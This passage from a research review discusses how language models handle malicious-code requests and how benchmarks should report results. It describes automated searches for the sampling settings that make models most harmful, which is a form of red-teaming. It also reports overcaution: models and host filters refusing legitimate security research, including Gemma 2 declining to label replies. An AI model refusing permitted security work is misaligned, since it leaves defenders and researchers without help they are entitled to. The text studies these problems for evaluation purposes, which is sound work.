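Sampling settings such as temperature seem to matter least. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched automatically for the settings that would make ten models most harmful, trying ten combinations of four settings on each model. The models became slightly more harmful or didn't change. Ten attempts are few for four settings, so more harmful combinations may exist. Still, temperature probably explains little of the difference between the results from Delft, where it was set to 0.7, and those of Li and colleagues, who used 0.9 for open models.

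### Refusing legitimate security work

People who defend computer systems also need to write and study attack code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that strict safeguards could interfere with security testing and malware research, and Young and Moody make a similar argument about teaching and vulnerability disclosure. Neither group measured how often this happens, but safeguards interfered with both studies. Gemma 2 refused to label harmful replies for Al-Kaswan and colleagues, and a hosting company blocked 123 of the prompts that Young and Moody wanted a model to sort.

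A simple way to penalise this behaviour is to take a model's safety score on malicious requests and subtract the share of innocent requests it fails to answer. In the PurpCode experiment, SafeCoder scored highest on malicious requests alone, but by this measure it is by far the worst, at 26 points compared with 94 for the model with both stages of PurpCode training.

If most people who ask about security have good reasons, the difference between a model's refusal rates on malicious and legitimate requests understates the effect on legitimate users. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 security requests are malicious, and that a model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It refuses 18 malicious requests and 98 legitimate ones.

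Few malware tests include suitable harmless requests. CyberSecEval 2, a later version of Meta's benchmark, measures a false refusal rate using harmless requests that sound like attacks. JailbreakBench, a general jailbreak test, pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless counterpart. Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected refusals of real users' requests but didn't judge which of them were mistakes.

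### What a fair comparison would report

Young and Moody recommend that makers of future test sets fix their selection rules in advance, use judges from several companies, report Fleiss' kappa with a margin of error and share one list of malware categories. Comparing models by size, safety training or training data requires a few more things:

- the exact release of each model, including whether it is a base or instruction-tuned version, and whether a host's filter was active;
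- separate counts of refusals, harmless alternatives, answers with warnings, plain answers and non-answers;
- separate results for code and knowledge requests, and for requests in words and requests that supply malicious code;
- the system prompt, the sampling settings and the number of replies per request;
- results on innocent requests that resemble the malicious ones;
- the judge's error rates for each model, measured against human labels.

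The last item makes it possible to correct the results. If a judge labels a share *s* of real refusals as refusals, and wrongly labels a share *f* of all other replies as refusals, then

true refusal rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

With s = 95% and f = 20%, a measured rate of 50% becomes 40% after correction. About 100 hand-labelled replies of each kind would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 6 points. For 29 models, that means several thousand labels, which is a lot of work but feasible for a research group.

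A group that lacks the resources to do this can still publish the models' replies, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did. Other researchers can then apply a new judge or count warnings differently without running the models again. This is especially useful for hosted models, which a company may later change or withdraw.
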